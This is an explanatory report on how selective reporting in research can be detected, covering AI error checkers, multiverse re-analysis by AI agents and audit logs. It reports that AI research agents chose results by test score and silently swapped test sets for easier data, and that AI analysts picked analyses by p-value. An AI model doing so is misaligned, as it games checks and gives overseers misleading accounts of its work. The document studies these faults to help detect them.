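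### Can a language model do the checking?

Software that reads a paper and lists possible errors has improved quickly, mainly at finding mistakes visible in the text. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers containing 91 errors. Each error was serious enough for a correction or retraction, and the papers' own authors had acknowledged it. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched a known error. Most of the errors were wrong equations, duplicated images or mismatched numbers. Only four concerned statistics and two the set-up of an experiment, so SPOT is a weak test of whether a model can detect selective reporting.

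A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested a system that divides a paper into parts and examines each at length. It found 89.7% of 29 wrong equations and proofs from SPOT, while a single call to the model Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2%. The improvement over 2025 is smaller than it appears from these figures, because Jayaram and colleagues graded less strictly than SPOT, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. o3 had also already done well on this type of error, finding 62.6% of SPOT's wrong equations and proofs when given four attempts.

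Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 180 errors into 15 recent machine-learning preprints. The best two AI reviewers found 81.1% and 76.7% of them, and most of those tested had false-positive rates below 10%. Real errors seem to be harder to find. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a checker identified the exact error in only 16% to 17% of withdrawn papers in computer science and mathematics. One reason it gives for the gap is that planted contradictions differ in style from the surrounding text.

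The most relevant result for selective reporting comes from psychology. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers, some of them by deleting text. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission. Unreported trials are also omissions, so they leave no wrong sentence for a checker to find.

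A language model can still save a reviewer time by finding what the authors did disclose. *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field* (Opritoiu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, found that a model correctly judged whether authors had given their experimental settings in 96% of 76 papers. But in eight of ten cases where the authors had falsely promised a link to the code in their checklist, the model took its evidence from the checklist. The reviewer should therefore remove the checklist before asking the model. Giving the model more material also helps. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found that an automated auditor of AI-written research was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with logs and code.

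### Questions for the authors

Many of the questions worth asking appear in a published checklist. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, in *REFORMS checklist template*, ask researchers to describe every model they trained, explain how they chose the final one and give the range of each hyperparameter. Researchers should also justify their baselines and explain how they calculated uncertainty. But a team can state its ranges without revealing how many combinations it ran or how often it looked at the test score, so the reviewer should ask for numbers:

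1. How many configurations did you evaluate for each method, including seeds, prompts and variants that you abandoned?
2. Which data did you use to choose the configuration in the main table, and what did you change after first seeing a test score?
3. How much tuning did each baseline receive, and why does the older method score lower here than in its original paper?
4. Which datasets, metrics and baselines did you try and leave out, and why?
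5. How did you choose the settings and seeds that differ between datasets?
6. What does "±" mean, how many runs does it cover, and did you leave out any runs?
7. Which version of the code and which configuration file produced the main table, and why have the results changed since the first preprint?
8. On how many test items was only the new method right, and on how many only the baseline?

Authors can answer these questions without accusing themselves of anything, whereas they are unlikely to say "yes" if asked whether they cherry-picked. If they no longer know how many configurations they tried, the reviewer can give them the break-even number and ask whether they might have tried more than that. The bird team, for example, would probably remember whether it had tried more than six.

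If training takes little compute, the reviewer can also ask the team to rerun both methods with five new seeds chosen by the reviewer and to report all ten scores. This removes luck in the choice of seeds, but not luck in the choice of the 1,000 photographs, which the new runs reuse. Only a test on new photographs would remove that too.

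## What do re-analysis and comparisons across papers reveal?

Researchers can look for selective reporting by comparing many papers. If two hundred teams report accuracies between 80% and 81% and hardly anyone reports 79%, some of them probably kept working on their results until they passed 80%. A reviewer who sees only one team's 80.3% has no reason to be suspicious. Researchers can also take the data behind a single paper and run the analyses its authors could have chosen instead.

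### Too many scores just above a threshold

Medical researchers often judge a prediction model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Researchers often call a model acceptable above 0.7, excellent above 0.8 and outstanding above 0.9, although these labels have no scientific basis.

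Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.78, and each new analysis gives an independent estimate with a standard deviation of 0.02. A team that keeps changing its analysis until the estimate exceeds 0.80 will need about six attempts on average. It then has a 58% chance of reporting a value between 0.80 and 0.81, and it will never report 0.79. If many teams do this, a histogram of published AUCs will have a dip just below 0.80 and a bump just above it.

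White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of 96,986 medical papers. They excluded confidence limits and values with only one decimal place, then compared a histogram of the rest with a smooth curve. The histogram had clear bumps just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and dips just below them, amounting to thousands of unexpected values. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC from each abstract.

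Journals could produce the same pattern by rejecting models that score 0.79. To check this, White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, and found a similar pattern. This suggests that authors are at least partly responsible. But the study covered only abstracts, and some of those authors may have reported a disappointing AUC in the paper while leaving it out of the abstract.

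A smooth histogram wouldn't prove that nobody selected their results, either. A team that always runs seven analyses and keeps the best will report about 0.81 on average, much like the team that stops at 0.80, but its results won't create a dip at any particular value. On machine-learning benchmarks, the score to beat is usually the published record, which keeps rising, so a histogram would have to show how far each paper's score was from the record at the time.

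### Accuracy that falls as samples grow

Among studies that diagnose mental illness from brain scans, larger ones tend to report lower accuracy, even though more training data should make a model better, or at least no worse. *Using Machine Learning and Structural Neuroimaging to Detect First Episode Psychosis* found a correlation of −0.41 between sample size and accuracy across studies of established schizophrenia. Across studies of first-episode psychosis, the correlation was −0.59 with one outlier excluded.

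Luck and selection could explain this. Small studies have large standard errors, so the luckiest ones report very high scores. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* showed this with scans from 1,868 people. A model trained and tested on the full dataset was right 61% of the time. In random samples from the same data, accuracy reached up to 95% with 20 people and up to 75% with 100. Large test sets prevented these errors, but larger datasets alone did not.

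Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned the explanation into a statistical model. True accuracy rises with sample size along a learning curve. Repeated use of the same data adds a bias that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and so does the random error. Teams then publish only accuracies above some threshold. The following figures use the settings from one of their simulations and an assumed threshold of 75%:

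| Sample size | True accuracy | Average estimate | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 76% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 79% |

The larger studies have better models, but the smaller ones look better in print.

Saidi and colleagues then used published accuracies to estimate how accurate models could be with unlimited data, and compared these estimates with the results of later, larger studies. For Alzheimer's disease they estimated 88%, and a later study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%. For schizophrenia the figures were 73% and 80%. Both later results were within the estimates' margins of error. For autism, however, they estimated 87%, with a margin from 80% to 93%, and a later study of 1,026 people reported only 75%, so even the corrected estimate seems to have been too optimistic.

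Differences in which patients are recruited could also explain the falling accuracy. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, point out that a small study can recruit similar patients who live near one hospital, while a large one has to accept more varied patients from many places. The larger study's lower accuracy then reflects a harder task. The depression study drew its samples at random from the same varied group, so it shows that small samples can produce very high scores without this difference. It doesn't show how much of the fall in published accuracy is due to luck, and both explanations are probably partly right.

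*Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that most of the studies it covered had fewer than 100 participants. Many had also used the full dataset to choose their input variables before splitting it, which is a form of leakage. This leakage inflates accuracy more in small samples, so reported accuracy can fall as samples grow even if no one left out failed trials.

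### Funnel plots and p-curves

Medical researchers use a standard chart, the funnel plot, to check for selective reporting. Each study is a point, with its result on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Without selection, the precise studies at the top lie close together and the imprecise ones at the bottom spread out evenly on both sides. If researchers don't publish small studies with poor results, one side of the bottom is missing. The paper on first episodes of psychosis found a significantly lopsided funnel.

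A lopsided funnel plot can have causes other than publication bias. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a 2026 review of models that predict whether facial nerve pain will return after surgery, plotted the models' AUCs and concluded that publication bias was likely. But these AUCs were measured on the training data, where overfitting inflates them, especially in small studies. An AUC near 1 also has a smaller standard error than one near 0.7 from the same number of patients, and this alone can distort the funnel. The review's test for asymmetry gave a negative value (t = −9.6). By the usual convention, the less precise AUCs were therefore lower, which is the opposite of what publication bias should produce.

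The p-curve, which Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced in 2014, is a histogram of the significant p-values from a set of studies. If an effect doesn't exist and nobody selects results, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 20% of the significant ones are below 0.01 and another 20% are between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, 74% of the significant ones are below 0.01 and only 3% are between 0.04 and 0.05. A cluster of p-values just below 0.05 suggests that researchers changed their analyses until they reached significance and then stopped.

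Like the histogram of AUCs, the p-curve can miss researchers who test many models and report only the best result. If each researcher tests 20 independent, worthless models and reports the smallest p-value, 28% of the significant p-values will be below 0.01 and 13% between 0.04 and 0.05, a pattern that looks like a weak but real effect.

Machine-learning papers rarely contain the data needed to draw either chart. In the papers on software faults that Destefanis and colleagues audited, fewer than half used significance tests, and most didn't show how much their results varied. One paper included 704 tests, so anyone making a p-curve would have to choose which p-value represented it. A typical paper compared five learning algorithms on ten datasets with three metrics, which gives 150 results. Many papers also used the same few collections of datasets, so their results were not independent.

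*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning reports, compared how often preprints and papers from named journals or conferences reported an improvement. A difference could reveal that successes are more likely to be published, but the comparison would miss failures that nobody had posted even as preprints. The review could not use funnel plots because it counted improvements without measuring their size.

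### Audits of whole fields

Auditors check each paper against a list of faults, so they don't need p-values. Destefanis and colleagues picked their papers at random from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023, so their percentages should roughly hold for the whole field. They found 427 faults in 101 papers, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. That number didn't fall over the five years, and highly cited papers were not noticeably better.

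This total is weak evidence about selective reporting, because selective reporting wasn't on the list of faults. The list did include faults such as keeping a paper behind a paywall.

McGreivy and Hakim looked for selection more directly in their review of papers on fluid equations, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024). Of 82 papers that compared machine learning with a standard method, 76 claimed that machine learning did better and only four that it did worse. They took this as a sign that researchers either don't publish negative results or present them as positive ones. The count alone is weak evidence, since most of the 76 papers used a weak baseline and might have found an improvement even if every team had published. Their close reading of the papers provides stronger evidence. Some papers gave the computing time for some equations but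 not others, and some used a strong baseline in the main text but a weaker one in the abstract.

Yuan and Tan, in *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, examined 423 studies published in 2023. In 56%, the abstract's conclusions focused selectively on significant results. In 24%, their authors recommended the system for clinical practice without testing it on data from elsewhere. These figures are mostly about wording. Readers can often find results missing from an abstract elsewhere in the paper, but not trials that the paper never mentions.

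### Running every defensible version

With a paper's data and code, an outsider can check how much its conclusion depends on the authors' choices. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis and reports all the results. Two reasonable ways to handle outliers, three ways to define the outcome and four sets of control variables give 24 versions. The fewer of these that support the published conclusion, the more it depends on the authors' choices.

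This used to take too much work for most papers. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave the work to AI agents:

1. One agent reruns the published analysis and checks that it gives the published result.
2. Another lists the choices that the authors could have made differently.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and picks the significance test before anyone has seen a new result.
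4. A fourth combines the valid options for the most important choices, adds a few questionable ones, and runs them all.
5. A fifth checks the code, and the fourth must fix any serious error before the work continues.

The agents re-analysed ten studies from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 per study. They reproduced all ten published results and ran 1,755 versions of the analyses in total. The direction of the effect usually held, but its statistical significance often didn't. In one study, all 216 versions gave the same direction, but only 30% were significant. In two others, no version was significant in the published direction. Five of the ten papers included an assurance that some choice or check was harmless, which the paper's own data contradicted.

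In one paper, of the several ways of constructing the sample that were examined, only the published one gave a p-value below 0.05. The details match the study labelled Paper G, whose published sample gave a p-value of 0.033. Several ways of correcting a problem in that sample gave p-values from 0.051 to 0.098, but with a more conventional test, all the corrected versions stayed below 0.05.

Gao and Xiao caution that such patterns "do not establish selective reporting or author intent." A paper's authors may have had a good reason for their sample that they didn't write down, or may have changed the analysis during peer review. The pattern can also arise by chance. If only one of five variants was significant, an author who ignored the results would still pick it a fifth of the time. The agents considered 10 to 28 choices in each of ten papers, and with that many comparisons they were likely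 to find a coincidence like this somewhere.

A low share of significant versions doesn't prove selection either. If a real effect has a p-value of 0.04, many harmless changes to the analysis will push it above 0.05. The share also depends on which model runs the process. When a model from another company repeated all the work, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one paper, 46% of its versions supported the conclusion, compared with 10% in the first run, because it left out a control that the first model used in every version.

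A multiverse analysis can take much more computation in machine learning than in the management studies, which mostly used regressions that run quickly. Each new architecture or seed requires another training run. Choices made after training, such as the metric or the test sets, take little computation to vary if the model's answers are available.

### Replaying an AI analyst

A multiverse analysis shows what the authors could have chosen, but not whether they made their choice because of the results. If an AI agent did the analysis, this can be measured, because a fresh copy of the agent has no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use the following method:

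1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one result, with its p-value and code.
2. The researchers draw many random subsets of the data and run that same code on each. They sort the subsets into favourable ones, where the p-value is no higher than the original, and unfavourable ones.
3. They give subsets of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and count how often the copies choose the same analysis.

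If the copies choose it equally often on both kinds of subset, the p-value needs no correction. Otherwise, with p for the original p-value, a for the share of copies that choose the analysis on favourable subsets and b for the share on unfavourable ones,

corrected p-value = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

They tried this on data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of how a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage affected fast-food employment. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify, and it reported that employment had risen, with a p-value of 0.025. Among nearly 3,000 copies of the model, 12.6% chose the same analysis on favourable subsets of the data and 7.2% on unfavourable ones. The formula raises the p-value to 0.043. Given the margin of error from the limited number of copies, it could be as high as 0.052, so the result no longer passes their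 test.

The p-values the copies reported for their own analyses bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the copies had switched to other analyses, for instance by measuring employment differently. They chose a given option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the lowest p-value. This selection was clear across the whole set, but someone reading the analyses one at a time would have found almost nothing wrong. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound.

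The experiment also shows why counting trials may not be enough. Another agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, listed the 26 analyses it had run on the same data and corrected for them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But its copies counted between 6 and 194 tests, and at least a quarter of them chose an analysis outside the original 26. The list therefore didn't cover everything the agent might have reported, even though correcting for it was enough to make the finding non-significant. Replaying the agent gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

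On the simulated data with no real effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's share of significant results from 98% to about 5%. But it detected a real effect of moderate size only 50% of the time, whereas a test fixed in advance would have detected it 79% of the time.

The method needs data from independent units, such as patients or restaurants. It doesn't cover time series, so in its present form it can't check a trading backtest. The researcher must fix the instructions before seeing any results. The agent must describe its analysis truthfully and choose that analysis often enough for the researchers to count it. The researchers have to repeat the test for each agent and task, because behaviour varies and changes quickly. For example, when they tested two newer models, they found no sign of the belief-driven drift that Miao and colleagues had reported.

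### Could anyone replay a human researcher?

Gunsilius and colleagues don't try to correct for choices made by people, because a person can't forget the data and start again. The nearest equivalent is to give the same data to other researchers. In one such project, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Comparing their results shows how much the choices matter, but not why a particular author made them. Rerunning that author's decisions would require hundreds of people with the same training and incentives, each working on a different subset of the data.

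An AI agent isn't a reliable substitute for a human researcher. In a pilot experiment, Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents six questions about stock-market data that human teams had also studied. Every agent fitted a trend line, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of the human teams had preferred, although the wording of the instructions may partly explain this. Rerunning these agents would have revealed their own habits rather than those of the human researchers.

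In a project run by people, the automated steps are easier to replay than the researchers' own decisions. If a program chose the hyperparameters, anyone with the program and the data can rerun it on new splits, which is essentially what nested cross-validation does. Rerunning the program doesn't reproduce the researchers' decisions, such as adding another architecture after a disappointing first search.

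### From a field to a named paper

Suppose a histogram contains 1,300 AUCs just above 0.80, where a smooth curve predicts 1,000. If the curve is right, selection accounts for about 300 of them, or 23%. That would be a serious problem for the field. But a particular paper with an AUC of 0.805 would still probably be innocent, and the histogram can't show which papers are not. The other methods also support different claims about a field and about a single paper:

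| Method | Claim about a field | Claim about a named paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bunching or p-curve | Some authors or journals selected results by a threshold | None |
| Accuracy against sample size, or funnel plot | Small studies may exaggerate, unless their task was easier | A high score from a small sample is unreliable, for whatever reason |
| Audit | How common a fault is, if the auditors sampled at random | The paper has the specific faults they found |
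| Multiverse analysis | How often conclusions depend on debatable choices, if the papers are a random sample | The conclusion depends on a certain choice, whatever the authors' reason for it |
| Replay | How strongly certain agents select on certain tasks | The agent's choice depended on the results, and by how much |

An arithmetically impossible score, by contrast, is direct evidence of an error in a named paper, but not of selective reporting. Even a multiverse analysis can be wrong about a paper, because its agents make mistakes and the choice of significance test is often debatable. Gao and Xiao therefore kept the ten papers they assessed anonymous, and recommend letting authors inspect and answer such an assessment before anyone publishes it with their names.

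## Why can a paper alone not rule out unreported experiments?

Suppose two labs submit the same paper, which reports that a new bird-recognition method beats an older one by 2.0 percentage points on 1,000 test photographs, with a standard error of 0.8. The first lab planned and ran a single experiment. The second ran 100 variants and reported only the one with the highest test score. That variant happens to be the experiment the first lab planned, with the same seed, so the text, code and reported seeds are identical.

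A gain of 2.0 points deserves more confidence if it comes from a single planned experiment than if it is the best of 100 attempts. If the new method is no better than the old one, a single planned experiment will show a gain of 2.0 points or more only 0.6% of the time. If a lab tries 100 variants that are all no better than the old method, and their errors are independent, the best will show such a gain 46% of the time.

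The argument has four steps:

1. The paper, code and seeds describe only the run that the lab reported.
2. A run that one lab planned as its only experiment can also be the best of another lab's 100.
3. The right confidence in the result depends on which of these happened.
4. Readers therefore can't work out the right confidence from the paper, code and seeds.

Authors can state how many experiments they ran, but readers have to take their word for it, because a lab that ran 100 can still write "we ran one experiment."

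Even statisticians who would say the other 99 runs don't matter need to know how likely the method was to work before the test. They hold that the evidence for a method lies entirely in its own data, which are the same in both labs. Suppose a method that works adds exactly 2 points and one that doesn't adds nothing. A measured gain of 2.0 points is then about 23 times as likely if the method works. If the one-run lab chose its method for a good reason and it had an even chance of working, the result raises that probability to 96%. If the other lab was trying variants of which only one in 100 works, the probability that its winner works is 19%. The paper doesn't show how the lab arrived at the method, so readers don't know which prior probability to use.

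Echenique and He (2021), in *Screening p-Hackers*, model two kinds of researcher who look for the cause of an outcome, such as a disease, among unlimited candidates. Experts have already narrowed the candidates to two, and the data rule out the wrong one. P-hackers have no prior knowledge of the cause and search until they find a factor that matches the outcome in every patient. Both publish a claim that fits the data perfectly, but the experts are right and the p-hackers are almost always wrong. If 30% of researchers are p-hackers, a claim has a 70% chance of being true, and readers can't improve on that estimate by examining the claim. Echenique and He suggest that dataset owners publish a version with added noise and test claims on the original, because p-hackers will often mistake the noise for a pattern.

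Signs such as a weak baseline or missing datasets can still justify suspicion of a particular paper. But the absence of such signs doesn't rule out unreported experiments, because the 100-run lab's paper is identical to the one-run lab's and shows none of them.

### Would a replication or the code settle it?

A successful replication on the same test set doesn't rule out luck, because a winner that happened to suit those 1,000 photographs will suit them again. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, propose that journals give a paper one badge if someone reproduces its results with the original code, and another if someone obtains them with newly written code. New code can expose a bug in the old code, but it still uses the same photographs. López-Moreno and colleagues admit that their scheme would not have caught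 wrong values in a common benchmark, which affected six years of research on graph learning.

A result can also be fully reproducible without supporting the paper's claim. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 recommendation algorithms from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven. Simple methods could beat six of those seven.

A test on fresh data would help. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a trading strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data. Those data didn't exist yet, so no earlier trial could have used them.

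Released code lets readers rerun the experiment that a lab chose to report. Both labs' code would produce the reported score, and neither lab has to include the scripts for the other 99 variants. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that researchers often shared the code for their main algorithm but not for tuning it or running the baselines. Even complete tuning code shows only the search that the researchers chose to release, and they may have run several others before it.

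Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, checked papers accepted at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found public code for only about 40% to 50%, depending on the conference. The share fell at all five in 2025. They also suspect that some results can't be reproduced because researchers picked the best checkpoint from several training attempts. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 AI systems that do research and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

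### When the hidden number doesn't matter

A very large effect on ample data is a good answer to the argument, because readers no longer need to worry about the number of trials. Suppose that, on a test of 10,000 photographs, only the new method is right on 570 and only the older one is right on 330. The gain is 2.4 percentage points, which is eight times the standard error of 0.3. A worthless variant would do this well about six times in 10 million billion. Even if the lab tried a billion such variants, the chance that any would reach 2.4 points is below one in a million.

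Few trading strategies can meet this standard. A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would need 64 years of data for its average excess return to be eight standard errors above zero.

The calculation also assumes that the lab didn't use earlier test scores to design later variants. Combining random answer sheets by majority vote, as described earlier, can raise a score to 13 standard errors above chance without any real improvement. A large effect doesn't rule out leakage or a poorly tuned baseline either, since neither depends on luck.

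### Two AI systems that saw the test scores

Experimenters can watch the selection happen in AI systems that do research. Luo and colleagues studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that use language models to plan experiments, run them and write a paper. Both have a scoring step that compares candidate experiments and selects which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues found that this step had access to the test scores.

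To find out whether the test scores affected the choice, they used an invented task in which a model sees a row of coloured shapes and must work out whether the row obeys a hidden rule. For each of 20 projects, they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. Each system chose from both versions ten times per project, or 200 times per version.

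| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

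Inverting the test scores changed which candidates the systems chose, so the systems had not ignored those scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate on training and validation data in 49% of trials, compared with none before the inversion. Agent Laboratory's choices changed in the same direction, but less.

This shows that test scores influenced the choice, but not how much this inflates the results in the systems' papers. In the original projects, the same candidate led on all three sets of data, so choosing by test score would usually have made no difference. The inflation would matter more when candidates' scores are close.

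Luo and colleagues also looked for three other faults, including leakage. They gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test items, so a model that had not trained on the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no sign of leakage in either system. But four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, because the system had replaced the test with a subset or with data it had generated. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither paper mentioned them. Luo and colleagues found the substitutions by reading the code and logs.

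When the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best published scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Neither system seemed to choose between two equally valid metrics based on which made its results look better, although both sometimes departed from the instructions. For example, Agent Laboratory reported only the first metric on the list in half of its runs, whether or not that metric made its results look better.

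### What an automated auditor could find

Luo and colleagues then used a language model, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that fault. The model classified each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Faults found | False alarms | Accuracy with logs and code | Faults found | False alarms |
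|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the model detected selection by test score with 53.5% accuracy, which could easily be chance, since guessing would give 50%. When it also had the logs and code, it found twice as many cases, with hardly any more false alarms.

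The experiment may understate what an auditor can do. The model is old, and the published instructions for detecting selection end with a question about leakage, apparently a copying error. If the model received that wording, it may have confused the two faults. A newer model could detect more signs of selection in a paper, but it couldn't tell the two labs' identical papers apart.

On the other hand, real logs may not record faults as clearly as these did. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. When they planted leakage in the code, they changed the logs to match.

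### How much is a flag worth?

Half of the projects in each test had the fault, which is probably not true of papers in general. Suppose 30% of papers selected their result by test score. The probability that a flagged paper did so follows from Bayes' rule. For the paper alone, it is

0.30 × 0.32 / (0.30 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.25) ≈ 0.35.

For 1,000 papers, of which 300 have the fault, the results would be:

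| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 300 papers with the fault | 96 | 201 |
| Flags on the 700 papers without it | 175 | 189 |
| Probability of the fault after a flag | 35% | 52% |
| Probability of the fault without a flag | 28% | 16% |

A flag based on the paper alone raises the probability of selective reporting only from 30% to 35%, and the absence of a flag lowers it only to 28%, so an editor would learn almost nothing from either. With logs and code, a flag is a good reason to look more closely, but nearly half of the flagged papers would still have no selective reporting. The auditor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 27% to about 3%, while finding as many cases, for a flag to mean a 90% probability of selective reporting.

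The 30% is an assumption. If 10% of papers had the fault, a paper flagged from its logs and code would have a 22% probability of having it. Some AI research may not have the fault. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two papers written by agents, whose human supervisors read every model call and all the code. The supervisors found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had dropped marketable claims and reported negative results instead. Two papers are a small sample, and the supervisors could reach this conclusion only because they had the full record.

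### Why logs are not proof either

A log is useful evidence against unreported experiments only if it includes every run. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit logs with their papers, but only for the experiments behind the papers' claims. The lab that did 100 runs could therefore comply by submitting an accurate log of only its best run.

Protecting a log against later changes doesn't ensure that it was accurate when written. A common method is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the entries before it, so any later edit breaks the chain. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added one to a program that runs an AI coding agent and writes its log. They then made the program omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the log was already false when the program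 wrote it.

Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used program of the same kind, as released. In 19 of 28 runs, its log left out actions that the model had requested and the program had refused. They noticed only because they had kept a second record outside the program. Omissions are hard to spot from a log alone. One AI examiner judged seven of the 14 logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also judged five of 13 faithful logs to be unfaithful.

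If several incomplete logs exist, their overlap can help estimate how many runs are missing from all of them. Suppose one log lists 60 runs, another lists 50, and 30 runs appear in both. The second log contains half of the runs in the first, so its 50 runs are probably about half of all runs, which puts the total at about 100. Together the two logs list 80 runs, so about 20 are missing from both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested a version of this method on AI agents whose logging software kept failing. The 95% margin of error contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable tests.

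The method works when losses are accidental and unrelated between logs. In simulations where the logs lost certain actions at 1.2 times the normal rate, and the remaining record couldn't show those actions, the margin contained the true number only 19% of the time. The margin was hardly wider than before, so there was no sign of the error in the result. Someone who wants to hide failed runs would probably delete them from every log, and the method misses that kind of loss.

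Even a complete log may not show whether a choice was sound or lucky. In *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026), simple programs chose which experiment to run next based on pilot runs. One program deliberately chose the experiment that looked least informative. With 96 pilot runs for every option, the best audit could identify only 121 of that program's 960 choices as poor. It couldn't settle the rest, mainly because it had to correct for so many comparisons at once.

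A log also covers only one project. If the 100-run lab ran its failed experiments on another computer, or under the name of a project it later abandoned, the log of the published project can be complete and still not include them.

### Selection is easier to establish than intent

If reliable logs show that a lab compared 100 variants by test score and published the best without mentioning the others, they establish selective reporting, but not whether the lab meant to mislead anyone. *Risk management in the use of published statistical results for policy decisions* (2023) gives two examples in which a policymaker receives only a final statement of confidence. In one, the researchers commit fraud to influence the decision, and in the other, they use a poor method because it is convenient. The policymaker can't tell from the statement which happened.

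Researchers also leave out results for reasons other than making a paper look better. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) reports interviews with data analysts about their published work. Some had omitted results that were not significant or didn't fit their theory, but others left results out because they deferred to co-authors or struggled to explain everything in one paper. An analyst who was second author on a paper said that many decisions in the writing "were against my wishes".

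In the systems that Luo and colleagues tested, the selection happened because the developers had given the scoring step access to the test scores, perhaps without thinking about the consequences. Someone who used the software might never have known. To establish intent, an investigator would need other evidence, such as a message in which an author suggests hiding the failed runs because they would weaken the paper.

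## Which disclosure practices would bring the missing runs to light?

Readers can learn about a lab's unreported experiments only if the lab discloses them or someone else kept a record. Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain this information, from stating a single number in the paper to having a journal review the plan before the experiment begins.

### Reporting the number of trials

The simplest disclosure is the number of trials. López de Prado, quoted in Benefits Canada, a pensions and workplace benefits publication, says that when journals receive a paper, "they don't know how many experiments the researcher has conducted". According to a CFA Institute summary of one correction method (2016), anyone who applies the method without this number has to assume one. A seven-step research protocol, outlined in Alpha Architect's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*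 (2018), therefore includes a question about how many variables researchers tried.

The number of trials alone doesn't show how much they overlap. In 2018 Frank Fabozzi and López de Prado published a template for disclosing multiple tests in a backtest. López de Prado followed it with a worked example, *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019), which recommends disclosing discarded results and uses them to calculate a strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio. If the researcher also publishes the returns of every trial, readers can estimate the effective number of trials themselves.

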